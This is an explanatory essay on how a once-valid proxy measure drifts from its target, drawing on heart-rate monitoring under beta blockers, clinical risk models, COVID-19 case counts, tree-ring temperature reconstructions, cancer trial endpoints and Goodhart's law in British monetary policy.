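# How a valid proxy metric goes out of date, and why the change is hard to detect

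## What makes a measure a valid proxy, and what does it mean for it to drift?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and act on in place of something that matters to them but is hard to measure. A proxy that once served them well can become misleading even though nobody has tampered with it and the instrument still works. For example, many people use their pulse to judge how hard they are exercising. A rule of thumb in Harvard Health's *Heart Health* sets the goal for hard intervals at 80% of 220 minus a person's age, which is 120 beats a minute for a 70-year-old. But a patient who starts taking a beta blocker, a drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the heart, might never reach the usual goal, however hard they exercise (Mayo Clinic, 2023). The patient's monitor still counts beats correctly, but a pulse of 110 now goes with much harder work than it did before the prescription.

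### Target, conditions, validation and anchor

The target is what the proxy is meant to stand for, here the intensity of the exercise. People settle for proxies because they have limited time and money. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that these limits lead people who build proxies for society's larger goals to rely on correlations, heuristics and samples.

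The conditions are everything besides the target that affects the proxy or its link to the target. For the pulse, they include the drug, the room temperature and the last cup of coffee. Metrologists, who study measurement, have a close equivalent called an *influence quantity*. Electropedia (2001) defines it as a quantity that is not the subject of the measurement but whose change affects the relation between the reading and the result. The entry adds that interpreting a reading requires knowing whether these quantities are within their specified range.

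Validating a proxy means checking it against the target, or against the best available measurement of the target, in a given period and population. That measurement, called the anchor measure, is closer to the target than the proxy is, but slower or more expensive. For exercise, oxygen uptake can serve as the anchor measure, though measuring it takes a laboratory. Mitchell, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of β-blockade on measures and reproducibility of heart rate, oxygen uptake*, gave 13 healthy young adults a single dose of the beta blocker metoprolol in some sessions and a placebo in others. To hold other conditions constant, they kept the room at 21 °C and forbade caffeine beforehand. At an effort that participants rated 13 on a scale from 6 to 20, heart rate averaged 146 beats a minute on placebo and 112 on the drug.

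Part of that fall reflected lighter work, because oxygen uptake at the same rated effort also dropped, from 31.0 to 27.5 millilitres per kilogram per minute. On a straight line through the readings at ratings 13 and 15, an uptake of 31.0 on the drug corresponds to a heart rate of about 120. So roughly 26 beats per minute of the difference come from the changed link between pulse and exertion, and the rest from lighter work. The drug also affected what oxygen uptake indicates about exertion. It lowered participants' maximal uptake by about 6 per cent, so the same uptake was a slightly greater strain.

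Anchor measures can be very expensive. The British survey that swabbed a representative sample of households for COVID-19, whether or not anyone had symptoms, cost £988.5 million from April 2020 to March 2023, according to *Comparison of Virus Watch COVID-19 Positivity, Incidence, and Hospitalization Rates*. In companies, the more common problem is that the anchor is slow or insensitive. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes proxies for a "north star" metric that may not change detectably in a single experiment. The company checks the proxies against a long-term holdback, a group of users who do not receive the changes chosen using the proxies. It also refits them every five to six months, partly because the method assumes stability over time, which may not hold.

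### Validity over a range of conditions

Theorists disagree about what validity is a property of. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this debate to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It describes one account, associated with Borsboom, that treats validity as a property of the instrument, based for example on a causal relationship between the measurement and the thing it measures. It also describes Kane's account, which treats validity as a property of the interpretation or use of the score. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, took a similar view of psychological tests and included the consequences of using a score in the assessment of validity.

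The two accounts differ on the beta blocker example. Harder exercise still raises the pulse of someone on the drug, so heart rate remains a valid measure of exertion on the causal account. But the inference from "below 120" to "not working hard enough" fails. The second account is more useful for studying drift because people act on such inferences. A claim of validity is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which it holds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, similarly asks researchers to state the intended interpretation, the population, the protocol and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

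Even a careful validation study samples only the conditions of its own time and place. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue this in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from their characteristics. They write that a single validation on outside data is "only a snapshot" and that every model has an expiration date, which usually goes unstated. They concede that good results from tens of varied settings would be reassuring, but these could not guarantee performance in a new hospital or a later year.

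One of their examples shows how a model can pass validation while depending on a condition that the test doesn't reveal. A deep-learning model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays reached a c-statistic of 0.78 on images held out for testing. (The c-statistic is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) Researchers then matched the fracture and non-fracture cases on patient characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model, and the c-statistic fell to 0.52. Most of the apparent skill had come from the circumstances of the scan. The first test could not reveal this because it randomly split one collection of images, so the training and test images came from the same scanners and hospital routines.

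The word "validated" makes such limits easy to forget. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the term "validation" ill defined and warns that people may wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. A precise description of the setting does not permanently solve the problem. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* points out that the setting may keep changing after the study ends, and the gap between validated and actual performance may widen as it does.

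### A model with one condition

A small model makes these ideas exact:

M = V + C + noise

M is the proxy, V the target, C a condition, and the noise is random error that averages zero. Suppose that across the cases of interest V has a variance of 4, C a variance of 0.25 and the noise a variance of 0.75, and that all three are independent. The variance of M is then the sum of these variances, 5. The covariance of M and V equals the variance of V, so their correlation is 4/√(4 × 5), or about 0.89, which would satisfy anyone who validated M at this point.

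If the variance of C then rises to 4 and everything else stays the same, the variance of M becomes 8.75 and the correlation drops to 4/√(4 × 8.75), or about 0.68. The variance of the target and the precision of the instrument haven't changed. The correlation drops because M also depends on C, which hardly varied during the validation but now does.

A proxy can also mislead when the averages change but the variances don't. Suppose V and C have their original variances, V averages 10 and C averages 0, so that M averages 10. Later the mean of V falls to 7 and the mean of C rises to 4, so M averages 11. The proxy has risen by 10 per cent even though the target has fallen by 30 per cent. Within each period M and V still correlate at 0.89, because changing the averages doesn't change the variances, so a researcher who repeated the correlation study in the second period would find nothing wrong.

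EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after cardiac surgery, drifted in a similar way in Great Britain and Ireland. The anchor here is the deaths themselves. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the average estimated risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent. The estimates were already too high in 2001, and by 2011 they were much further above the observed rate. The c-statistic moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so EuroSCORE still separated riskier patients from safer ones about as well as before.

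### Correlation, slope and offset

The link between a proxy M and its target V has a strength (the correlation), a slope (how far M moves when V moves by one unit) and an offset (a constant amount by which M reads too high or too low). Any of these can change while the others stay the same, and they matter for different decisions.

A weaker correlation leads to more mistakes in decisions that rank or select, such as which patients to see first or which schools to inspect. Suppose the quantities in the model are normally distributed and we pick two cases at random. If the correlation is 0.89, the case with the higher M also has the higher V about 85 per cent of the time. If the correlation is 0.68, this falls to about 74 per cent.

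Official counts of COVID-19 cases in the United States lost much of their correlation with infections in 2022. Santillana, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests*, compared the monthly counts with a large online survey and with concentrations of the virus in wastewater. Up to January 2022, the counts correlated at 0.96 with the survey and 0.79 with the wastewater. Then the federal government distributed home tests on a massive scale, with no central system for collecting results, while official testing declined. From February 2022, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.31. The survey and the wastewater still agreed with each other (0.92 before, 0.89 after), which is good reason to think the official counts had changed. The later correlations are rough because they rest on only about eleven monthly values. The gap in totals is harder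 to dismiss, since the survey implied about 79 million confirmed infections over those months and the official record held 25 million.

A changed offset leaves rankings intact but distorts any decision that compares M with a fixed threshold, or this year's level with last year's. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two British models of cardiovascular risk. The two ranked patients almost equally well, with c-statistics of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 per cent, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second 206. The example compares two models at one time, whereas drift happens to one model over time. But if a model's predictions changed from resembling the first model's to resembling the second's, the number of men selected would nearly double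 while its c-statistic hardly changed.

A changed slope makes decisions about amounts unreliable, such as how much harder to train or how much improvement a programme has produced. The beta blocker changes both the slope and the offset. Harvard Health mentions a suggestion that patients lower their heart-rate goal by as much as the drug has lowered their resting pulse, usually around 10 beats per minute, but cautions that this may not be enough because the drug can also blunt the rise that comes with exercise. Figures from Mitchell and colleagues support this caution. Resting heart rate fell by 9 beats per minute, but heart rate during exercise was about 26 lower at the same oxygen uptake, so subtracting only the resting drop would leave about 17 unaccounted for.

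This happens in the model when C depends on V. If C falls by 0.25 for each unit that V rises, M rises by only 0.75. An observer who still assumes a slope of 1 will then mistake a gain of 4 in the target for a gain of 3.

A second slope also matters, because users of a proxy infer V from M. For each one-unit increase in M, the best estimate of V rises by the variance of V divided by the variance of M. In the model, that ratio is 0.8 at first and 0.46 once the variance of C has risen to 4. If a case is 5 points above average on M, the best estimate of its V is 4 points above average in the first period and only 2.3 in the second. Someone who keeps using the old slope will overestimate V when M is above average and underestimate it when M is below average. Medical statisticians check for this error with the calibration slope, where a value below 1 indicates that risk estimates are too extreme.

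Psychologists call stable slopes and offsets measurement invariance, and they test for it. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* explains that equal slopes (metric invariance) allow a researcher to compare relationships between variables across groups. Comparing averages also requires equal offsets (scalar invariance). The same tests work across time. Complete invariance can be hard to find. *Testing for Measurement Invariance (MI)*, which examined questionnaires on discrimination and resilience among Black women living with HIV, did not find it at any step it tested, although enough items held steady to compare averages.

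### What counts as drift

Proxy drift is a change over time in the relationship between a proxy and its target that makes a once valid proxy misleading. Several other faults resemble it but need different remedies.

Averaging more readings reduces random error but not drift. In the model, the noise in an average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of less than 0.09, while a shift of 4 in the mean of C still has its full effect. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes people more confident in a drifted proxy without correcting it.

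Other proxies were never valid. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports earlier work in which AI models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with their general capability. If those benchmarks measured capability rather than safety from the start, they have not drifted. The correlation alone does not prove this, because more capable models might also be safer. But *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a standard under which a test should correlate with tests of similar phenomena and with no others, so the correlation does raise doubt about the benchmarks. The distinction matters because readings taken before a proxy drifted are still good, while a proxy that was never valid has no good readings.

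Gaming means deliberately raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the target. In the model, someone raises C on purpose. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, concerns this behavior. Gaming can cause drift, but drift can also happen without it. The heart patient has no reason to want a low pulse reading, and Americans who tested themselves at home were not trying to hide an epidemic.

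Finally, people may change their minds about what they want to measure. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) gives the example of media platforms that treat the time users spend on an item as a sign of its relevance to them. If a platform decides to measure users' well-being instead, it needs a new proxy, even though viewing time may still track relevance as well as before. By contrast, if users start leaving videos running in empty rooms, the proxy has drifted, because viewing time tracks relevance less well while the target is unchanged.

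"Proxy drift" is not an established term. The closest established terms are calibration drift in clinical prediction, instrumental drift in metrology, failure of measurement invariance in psychology, and real and virtual drift in machine learning (real drift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, and virtual drift is a change in the inputs alone). Two other close terms are "metric nonstationarity", from *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, and "proxy failure", from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023). None of these means quite the same thing as proxy drift. Metric nonstationarity includes revisions of the target, and proxy failure concerns measures that have become targets. Instrumental drift is narrower, because JCGM's entry *instrumental drift* limits the term to changes in the measuring instrument and excludes changes in a recognised influence quantity,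 so it does not cover the beta blocker example.

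## How can the link break when nobody is gaming the measure?

The beta blocker changed the link between pulse and exertion by acting on the heart, which is one step in the causal chain from exertion to pulse. Such a chain can also break at other steps, even when nobody is trying to change the proxy.

### Where links break

Sometimes a factor that used to be constant begins to vary, as C did in the model M = V + C + noise when its variance rose. Siberian forests are a real example. Climate researchers use the width of trees' annual rings as a proxy for past summer temperatures, but growth also depends on when the snow melts. *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) describes work by Vaganov and colleagues, who combined Siberian tree-ring data with a model of tree growth. They concluded that winter precipitation had been increasing since the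 1960s, which delayed the melt and the start of the growing season. A warm July after a late start may leave a narrower ring than an equally warm July used to.

A proxy can also fail when the target moves outside the range in which people established the relation. Suppose a farmer in a dry region judges a year's rainfall from the harvest. This works in dry decades because more rain means more grain. But in a year wet enough to waterlog the fields, the harvest shrinks, and anyone who still reads a small harvest as a sign of drought will mistake a very wet year for a dry one. The crop's response to rain hasn't changed. Harvests always rose with rain up to a point and then fell, but the dry decades covered only the rise.

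A different factor may become the limiting one. Suppose summer warmth allows a tree to grow 0.1 mm per degree Celsius, the water supply allows 1 mm, and the tree's growth that year is the smaller of the two. At 8 °C the ring is 0.8 mm wide, and each extra degree adds 0.1 mm until 10 °C. Above that, the ring stays at 1 mm however warm the summer gets, and its width depends on rain. This can happen without any change in the water supply, whose effect was too small to notice while cold limited growth.

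The population a proxy measures can also change. Average pay is a common proxy for how well individual workers are doing. If five workers earn 10 an hour and five earn 30, the average is 20. If two of the low earners then lose their jobs, the average among those still employed rises to 22.5, although nobody has had a raise.

Changes in the measuring procedure have similar effects. Laboratories traditionally measure wood density with X-rays. A cheaper method measures how much blue light the wood reflects, but discolouration can distort the result. *Exploring potential drivers of divergence in tree-ring based temperature reconstructions* (Kunz, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to trees from two areas of the Yukon, in north-west Canada, and found that the blue-light series departed further from the temperature trend. A laboratory that switched methods partway through a long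 series could therefore mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the trees.

### A later step between proxy and target

Some proxies record an earlier event than the target does, so the link also depends on what happens between the two events. Cancer trials, for example, often use progression-free survival (the time until a patient's disease gets measurably worse or the patient dies) as a proxy for overall survival (the time until death from any cause). Progression comes sooner than death, so a trial can report earlier.

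For a patient whose disease progresses, overall survival is the sum of two periods:

overall survival = progression-free survival + survival after progression

Broglio and Berry (2009) used simulated trials to study how the time patients live after progression affects the chance of detecting a benefit in overall survival. A simplified calculation shows why this time matters. Suppose progression-free survival averages 8 months, with a standard deviation of 8 months, and a new drug raises the average by 3 months. Suppose also that the drug has no effect after progression, that the times before and after progression are independent, and that researchers follow every patient until death.

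If survival after progression averages 3 months with a standard deviation of 3, overall survival has a standard deviation of √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5 months. Its correlation with progression-free survival is 8/8.5, or 0.94. If survival after progression instead averages 24 months with a standard deviation of 24, the standard deviation of overall survival rises to about 25 months and the correlation falls to 0.32.

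The number of patients a trial needs to detect a given difference in averages grows with the square of the standard deviation. A trial that needs 300 patients to detect the 3-month gain in progression-free survival would need about 340 to detect the same gain in overall survival in the first case, and 3,000 in the second. The gain is also smaller in relative terms. Three months adds 27 per cent to an average survival of 11 months, but only 9 per cent to one of 32 months.

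In this calculation the drug still prolongs life by 3 months on average, however long patients live after progression. A trial of 300 patients that finds no significant gain in overall survival is therefore weak evidence that progression-free survival was misleading. Unlike in the model M = V + C + noise, the extra variation comes from the target rather than the proxy.

The proxy misleads if survival after progression differs between the two arms of the trial. Suppose patients in the control arm receive the new drug once their disease progresses, and it extends their lives by 3 months. Progression-free survival is still 3 months longer in the new-drug arm, but average overall survival is now the same in both arms. That trial compares early with late use of the drug, so it cannot show what the drug does for patients who would otherwise never receive it.

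Both problems can develop as oncologists gain more treatments to offer after progression. Progression-free survival may have predicted overall survival well in a particular cancer when doctors could do little after the first drug failed. When effective second and third treatments become available, the same difference in progression-free survival becomes weaker evidence of longer life, even if radiologists read the scans as before.

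### The same proxy can help or harm

Whether a proxy remains useful after a change depends on which part of the chain has changed. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show this with a small simulation. An outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, and the analyst can observe only C₂. A third variable, X, has no effect on Y but carries information about the hidden cause:

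Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁ could be a patient's underlying physiological state, and X could be a laboratory measurement that reflects it. At the start, C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Zuo and Wang then created environments with one change each. In some, they raised the mean of C₁ by between 0 and 4. In others, they added random noise, with a standard deviation between 0 and 4, to either C₂ or X. They fitted two linear formulas to pooled data from 60 such environments. One predicts Y from C₂ alone, and the other from both C₂ and X. They tested both formulas in new environments without refitting.

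When no variable changes, their equations give an expected squared error of about 2.4 without the proxy, X, and 1.6 with it. When the mean of the hidden cause, C₁, rises by 4, the errors are 13.1 and 4.8. The proxy helps more in this case because X rises with C₁, so the formula that includes it can partly follow the change. Noise in C₂ changes neither error. Noise in X makes the proxy less useful, and once the noise's standard deviation passes about 2, the formula with the proxy has the larger error. At a standard deviation of 4, the error is 5.0 with the proxy and 2.4 without it.

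An analyst who sees only C₂ and X cannot always tell which of these has happened. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 either to C₁ or directly to X raises the variance of X from 3 to 19, and the joint distribution of C₂ and X is the same either way. But using the proxy cuts the expected error from 18.4 to 6.3 if the noise is in C₁, and doubles the expected error if the noise is in X alone.

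Zuo and Wang also built a method for choosing whether to use the proxy in each environment, based on the variances and correlation of C₂ and X. Its average error in the main simulation was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. When tested on changes that look identical in C₂ and X, it could not match the better of the two fixed choices in both cases. They conclude that resolving such cases requires information from outside those variables, such as which changes are likely to occur. The simulation is deliberately simple, with linear relations and one hidden cause, but more data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, because it comes from the structure of the problem.

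### Why tree rings track temperature

Tree rings are an unusually well-studied example of a proxy that may have drifted. Thermometer records in most places go back a century or two at most, while living and preserved wood can extend a climate record back a thousand years or more. Researchers take thin cores from trees, date each ring, and measure either its width or its maximum latewood density, the density of the densest wood the tree forms late in the growing season.

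The method works best where cold limits growth, near the highest or most northerly places where trees can survive. At some northern sites, a tree adds wood for as little as four weeks a year, according to D'Arrigo and colleagues. A warm summer there lets the tree form more cells with thicker cell walls, so the ring tends to be wider and its late wood denser. Density is often the better proxy because width depends more on conditions in earlier years.

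To turn rings into temperatures, researchers first remove the effect of ageing, since rings usually become narrower as a tree grows older and their density changes too. In this step, called detrending, they fit a smooth curve to each tree's measurements, keep the departures from that curve, and average these across trees. They then compare the result with thermometer readings from the years when both exist, fit a relation between them, and apply it to earlier centuries. The thermometers are the anchor measure, and the reconstruction assumes that trees in 1300 responded to temperature as trees did in the calibration years.

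### The divergence problem

In the mid-1990s Jacoby and D'Arrigo reported that white spruces in Alaska had become less sensitive to temperature in recent decades. Briffa and colleagues (1998) then found that wood density across much of the far north had not kept pace with warming since about the 1960s. Researchers call this the divergence problem. The trend in the rings can drift away from the trend in thermometer readings, their year-to-year changes can stop matching, or both.

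D'Arrigo and colleagues tested the second form in a combined series of ring widths from across Alaska. They compared year-to-year changes in growth with year-to-year changes in June–July temperature, so that a difference in long-term trend could not affect the result. The correlation was 0.62 for 1910–1969 and 0.31 for 1970–2002, which means temperature accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation in growth changes in the first period and about 10 per cent in the second.

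The difference between those two correlations is not conclusive, because the second is based on only 33 years. A standard test that treats the years as independent gives a probability of about 0.07 of seeing a difference this large by chance. But the correlation between ring width and July–August precipitation changed at the same time, from weakly negative early in the century to between 0.3 and 0.4 by its end. This would be expected if water had begun to replace warmth as the factor limiting growth.

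Trees at a site in the Yukon seem to have passed the temperature at which they grow best. A straight line fitted to ring widths and temperatures before 1965 consistently predicted wider rings than the trees produced from 1965 to 1999. An upside-down U fitted better, with its peak at average temperatures of 12.4 °C in July and 10.0 °C in August. Summers had consistently exceeded both since the 1960s. Beyond such a peak, the proxy is ambiguous as well as weak. If growth falls off equally on both sides, July averages of 11.4 °C and 13.4 °C produce the same ring width, and a researcher cannot tell from the ring alone which temperature produced it.

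D'Arrigo and colleagues, some of whom had published this finding in 2004, later qualified it. The temperatures came from the nearby Dawson weather station, and two research groups had corrected its record for changes at the station in different ways. The 2004 study used the version that showed steeper warming. With the other version, the divergence would be considerably weaker but still present, and the two optimum temperatures would have to change.

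Divergence can also distort temperature estimates for earlier centuries. If researchers calibrate on years that include it, their formula links modest growth to high temperatures. The formula then overestimates temperatures for earlier periods of modest growth, which makes recent warming look less unusual than it was. Many researchers avoid this by leaving recent decades out of the calibration. But that shortens the period available for checking the proxy and removes the warmest years, which are the best test of how trees record warmth.

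Trees may also have stopped tracking temperature in earlier warm periods, when there were no thermometer readings to reveal it. Cook and colleagues (2004) tested this by comparing eight northern tree-ring series with six from further south. The two groups moved together reasonably well for most of the past thousand years and separated markedly only after about 1950, which suggests that the divergence is recent and perhaps a result of human activity. However, the comparison used only 14 series, and few of the trees sampled go back to the medieval warm period, where the evidence matters most.

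### Rival explanations

Many things changed in northern forests during the same decades, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. Drought, warming beyond the optimum temperature for tree growth, and late snowmelt are possible causes. Another is "global dimming", a decline in the sunlight reaching the ground because of air pollution and changes in cloud. D'Arrigo and colleagues cite estimates of a 4 to 6 per cent decline between 1961 and 1990. Briffa and colleagues suggested that increased ultraviolet light may have damaged trees as the ozone layer thinned, but they found only marginally significant correlations in some regions. Local sulphur dioxide pollution is another possible cause in places such as Japan.

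These explanations predict divergence in different places. Drought should do the most harm at warm, dry sites and should strengthen the link between growth and rain. Dimming should matter most in cloudy northern forests, where light is already scarce. In dry places, a small loss of sunlight might help trees by reducing evaporation. An optimum temperature should matter only where summers have become warm enough to exceed it.

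Different observations favour different causes. In Alaska, Lloyd and Fastie found that growth declines were more common at warmer and drier sites, which supports drought as the cause. Yet divergence across the hemisphere seemed strongest in the far north, which fits dimming better. Even neighbouring trees can differ. At two sites in southern Alaska, Driscoll and colleagues found one group of trees that grew faster as the climate warmed after 1950 and another group that did not. Averaging such groups would give a weak response that describes neither group. D'Arrigo and colleagues concluded that there was probably no single cause, and that the mix of causes varied by place and species.

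More recent work in Siberia found roughly the reverse of the earlier picture, in which northern trees diverged most. *Assessment of non-stationary tree growth responses in the forest-tundra and southern taiga*, by Kirdyanov, Arzac and colleagues, compared larches at the northern edge of the forest with larches more than 1,600 km to the south. In the north, wood density had a correlation of 0.66 with summer temperature, and the link stayed stable over time. In the south, the link was strong in the early 20th century, weakened rapidly in the 1930s, and was mostly insignificant after the mid-1960s.

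The dates and the rain data also fit poorly with the usual explanations. The southern decline began decades before the 1960s, and Kirdyanov and colleagues found no sign that rain had become more important to wood density there. They suggest that southern summers may have become warm enough to stop limiting growth. But the site lies in a populated region where heavy logging altered the flow of water, and they could not rule out past fires or insect outbreaks. The comparison is also limited because the southern density record comes from 15 samples at one site, and the northern one stops in 2011, before the most recent warming.

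### How much of the divergence comes from the methods?

All these explanations depend on the trees having changed their response to temperature. But researchers compare a processed average of many trees with a chosen temperature series, and either the processing or the choice of series can also produce a gap.

The choice of temperature series matters because days and nights have not warmed equally. In the southern Canadian Rockies and nearby ranges, Wilson and Luckman (2003) found that ring width and density had become less sensitive to average summer temperature. Average and night-time temperatures had risen faster there than daytime maximums. When they used the trees to reconstruct daytime maximums instead, the tree rings and the temperature record no longer diverged. Trees at cold sites may respond mainly to daytime warmth. If so, these trees were still tracking the same thing, and researchers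 had mistaken a growing gap between average and daytime temperatures for a change in the trees.

*Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains* (Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of the methods. The density records that Briffa and colleagues used in 1998 ended in 1983, before most of the recent warming. In 2022 and 2023, Kunz and colleagues sampled at least 50 living trees at each of nine new sites between Utah and the Arctic, while the 1998 study typically had 12 to 15 per site. They included young trees as well as old ones.

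They first followed the 1998 method, matching the tree-ring series to the thermometer record over 1893–1950 and then tracking how the two diverged. By 2020 the tree-ring series underestimated temperature by more than 1 °C. This confirms that the divergence Briffa's group reported was not an artifact of their sample or of the year their data ended.

Next they changed the detrending. The curve used in 1998 follows each tree's measurements closely, so it can remove part of a climate trend along with the effect of age. For example, a tree that sprouted in 1950 has lived only in a warming climate. Warming raises its density over its lifetime while ageing lowers it, and a curve fitted to the raw measurements cannot separate the two effects. The newer "signal-free" method estimates the variation that the trees share, which is mostly due to climate, and removes it before fitting the age curve, so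 the warming stays in the final series.

They also changed the season. The 1998 study compared all trees with the average for April to September. Kunz and colleagues found that density at their two southernmost sites depended most on August alone, while at the three northernmost sites it depended on May to August. Each change closed part of the gap:

| Method | Northern sites | Southern sites |
|---|---|---|
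| 1998 detrending, April–September | −1.49 °C | −1.14 °C |
| Signal-free detrending, April–September | −0.90 °C | −0.38 °C |
| Signal-free detrending, best season for each site | −0.33 °C | −0.12 °C |

The figures show how far the trees' trend in daily maximum temperature was below the thermometers' over 1951–2020. When Kunz and colleagues combined the five northern sites into one series and compared it with temperatures across the whole region, the shortfall was only 0.09 °C.

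They also credit the larger samples of mixed ages, but their figures support this less clearly. The full sample agreed slightly better with temperature from year to year than a subset of only the oldest trees did, but its effect on the trend was mixed. Over 1984–2020, the shortfall with all trees was smaller in the north (0.86 against 0.97 °C) and larger in the south (0.74 against 0.66 °C). Kunz and colleagues call this result ambiguous and note that young trees can make it harder to preserve a warming trend.

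Someone who tries enough methods could eventually find one that makes the gap disappear. The choice of season holds up well against this objection, because Kunz and colleagues picked each season by how well it matched the changes from one year to the next, after removing any long-term trend. They therefore didn't select for the better match in trend. The choice of detrending method is harder to defend. They had independent reasons to prefer the signal-free method, which had worked well elsewhere in the region, but they also justify it partly by the result's better fit to the thermometers. That argument is weak if the question is whether trees still follow the thermometers at all.

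The choice of season also hides a real change. In the north, the link between tree-ring density and spring and early-summer temperatures has weakened since the 1960s, while the link with July and August temperatures has held steady or strengthened. Density is therefore a somewhat worse proxy for April-to-September temperature now than it was in the early 20th century.

Differences in elevation may also explain some of the disagreement. Most of the northern sites in the 1998 network that Kunz and colleagues compared with their own lay 221 to 822 metres lower, where they estimate temperatures to be 1 to 5 °C higher. Cold limits growth less at such sites, so warming could more easily remove that limit. Both groups could then be right about the trees they sampled. Selecting sites to avoid divergence raises a similar problem. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe a Northern Hemisphere reconstruction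 built from 15 series that showed no divergence from local temperatures. The reconstruction still showed warming of only 0.18 °C per decade between 1970 and 2000, against 0.32 °C in the thermometer record, although this gap also closed when the researchers used summer maximum temperatures. Because they chose the series for their recent agreement with local temperatures, the result cannot show how common such agreement is among trees in general.

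In the southern Rockies, the year-to-year correlation between density and temperature has fallen since the 1960s, and this decline remained after every adjustment to the trend. In the combined southern series, the correlation was statistically insignificant during the 1980s and 1990s. The decline was fairly even across months, so a shift in the growing season does not explain it. The largest underestimates of temperature coincided with droughts around 1960 and in the 1980s and 2000s, and the errors have become more closely correlated with drought over time. Unlike EuroSCORE, which kept its ability to rank patients while its average level drifted, density in these trees still follows the long-term warming but has become less reliable for identifying which summers were warm.

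A growing gap between a proxy and its anchor is therefore not enough to show that the proxy has drifted. The processing may have removed part of the signal, or the reference series may measure something slightly different from what the proxy has always tracked. Researchers can test for this by keeping the raw measurements fixed and varying the processing and the reference series. Changing the detrending and the season removed nearly four-fifths of the original shortfall in the northern Rockies and nearly nine-tenths in the south. The loss of year-to-year agreement in the south is a better candidate for real drift, because it persisted under different methods and has a plausible physical cause.

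## What changes when the drifting proxy is also being optimised?

Unlike trees, people may try to raise the proxy that measures them, and a change in conditions can then also change what they do. Take the model M = V + C without the noise, and suppose a team has ten units of effort to put into raising M. Each unit raises V by 1 or C by 0.5, so the team puts all its effort into V, and both M and V rise by 10. Conditions then change so that a unit of effort raises C by 2. The team still puts its effort where it raises M most, so it moves all of it to C. M now rises by 20, so the team's recorded performance doubles, even though V doesn't rise at all.

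The failure required both the change in conditions and the optimisation of M. If the team had gone on working as before, the change would have done no harm, because M and V would still have risen by 10. Optimising M also did no harm while improving V was the easier way to raise M. The team need not have intended to cheat, since they may have noticed only that one way of working scored better than another.

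In this example, the team switches all its effort from V to C as soon as a unit of effort raises C by more than 1. Real work usually has diminishing returns, which make the shift more gradual. Suppose x units of effort raise V by √x, while y units raise C by 0.5√y at first and by 2√y later. The team gets the highest M by spending 8 of its 10 units on V in the first period and 2 in the second. The gain in M still doubles, from 3.5 to 7.1, while the gain in V halves, from 2.8 to 1.4.

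Simply choosing the highest scorer can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the variance of C rises from 0.25 to 4 while those of V and the noise stay the same. If all three are normally distributed, the best of 100 cases at first scores about 5.6 points above average on M and is 4.5 points above average on V. After the change, the winner scores 7.4 points above average on M but is only 3.4 above average on V, even though none of the candidates did anything differently.

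### Goodhart's law and the British money equations

The best-known statement about failures of this kind comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to target the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that countries had targeted. At a conference that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside and had only limited evidence for it.

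In Britain, the relation that failed linked broad money (M3, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits) to income, prices and interest rates. Goodhart and Crockett published estimates of such relations in *The importance of money* (1970). Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted new equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The M3 equation's predictions were too low in nine of the ten, and eight of those errors were statistically significant. The equation for companies' M3 holdings was off by more than 11 per cent in its worst quarter. The equation for narrow money, mostly cash and current accounts, had significant errors in only two quarters.

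A reform in 1971 had changed the banking system. Before it, the authorities capped bank lending, and the main banks ran a cartel that fixed interest rates. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that this gave the banks no reason to compete for deposits by offering higher rates. The reform ended both the caps and the cartel. Banks began bidding for large deposits, which gave companies a reason to hold more money at any given level of income. The cartel had kept the pattern of interest rates fixed for decades, so nobody knew what would happen when that pattern shifted. Hacche found no significant effect of deposit rates in data from before the reform. When he extended the data to 1972 and included the rate banks now paid on certificates of deposit, the growth of M3 became easier to explain.

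Targeting can hardly have caused this breakdown, because Britain did not announce targets for broad money until 1976. The government had limited credit from 1969 to 1971, but *The long road to 1981* stresses that these limits were not a target for the money supply. Goodhart does count Britain among the countries that adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s, and officials were using the equations to guide policy. Even so, the British case looks more like drift after a reform than a measure collapsing under pressure to meet a target.

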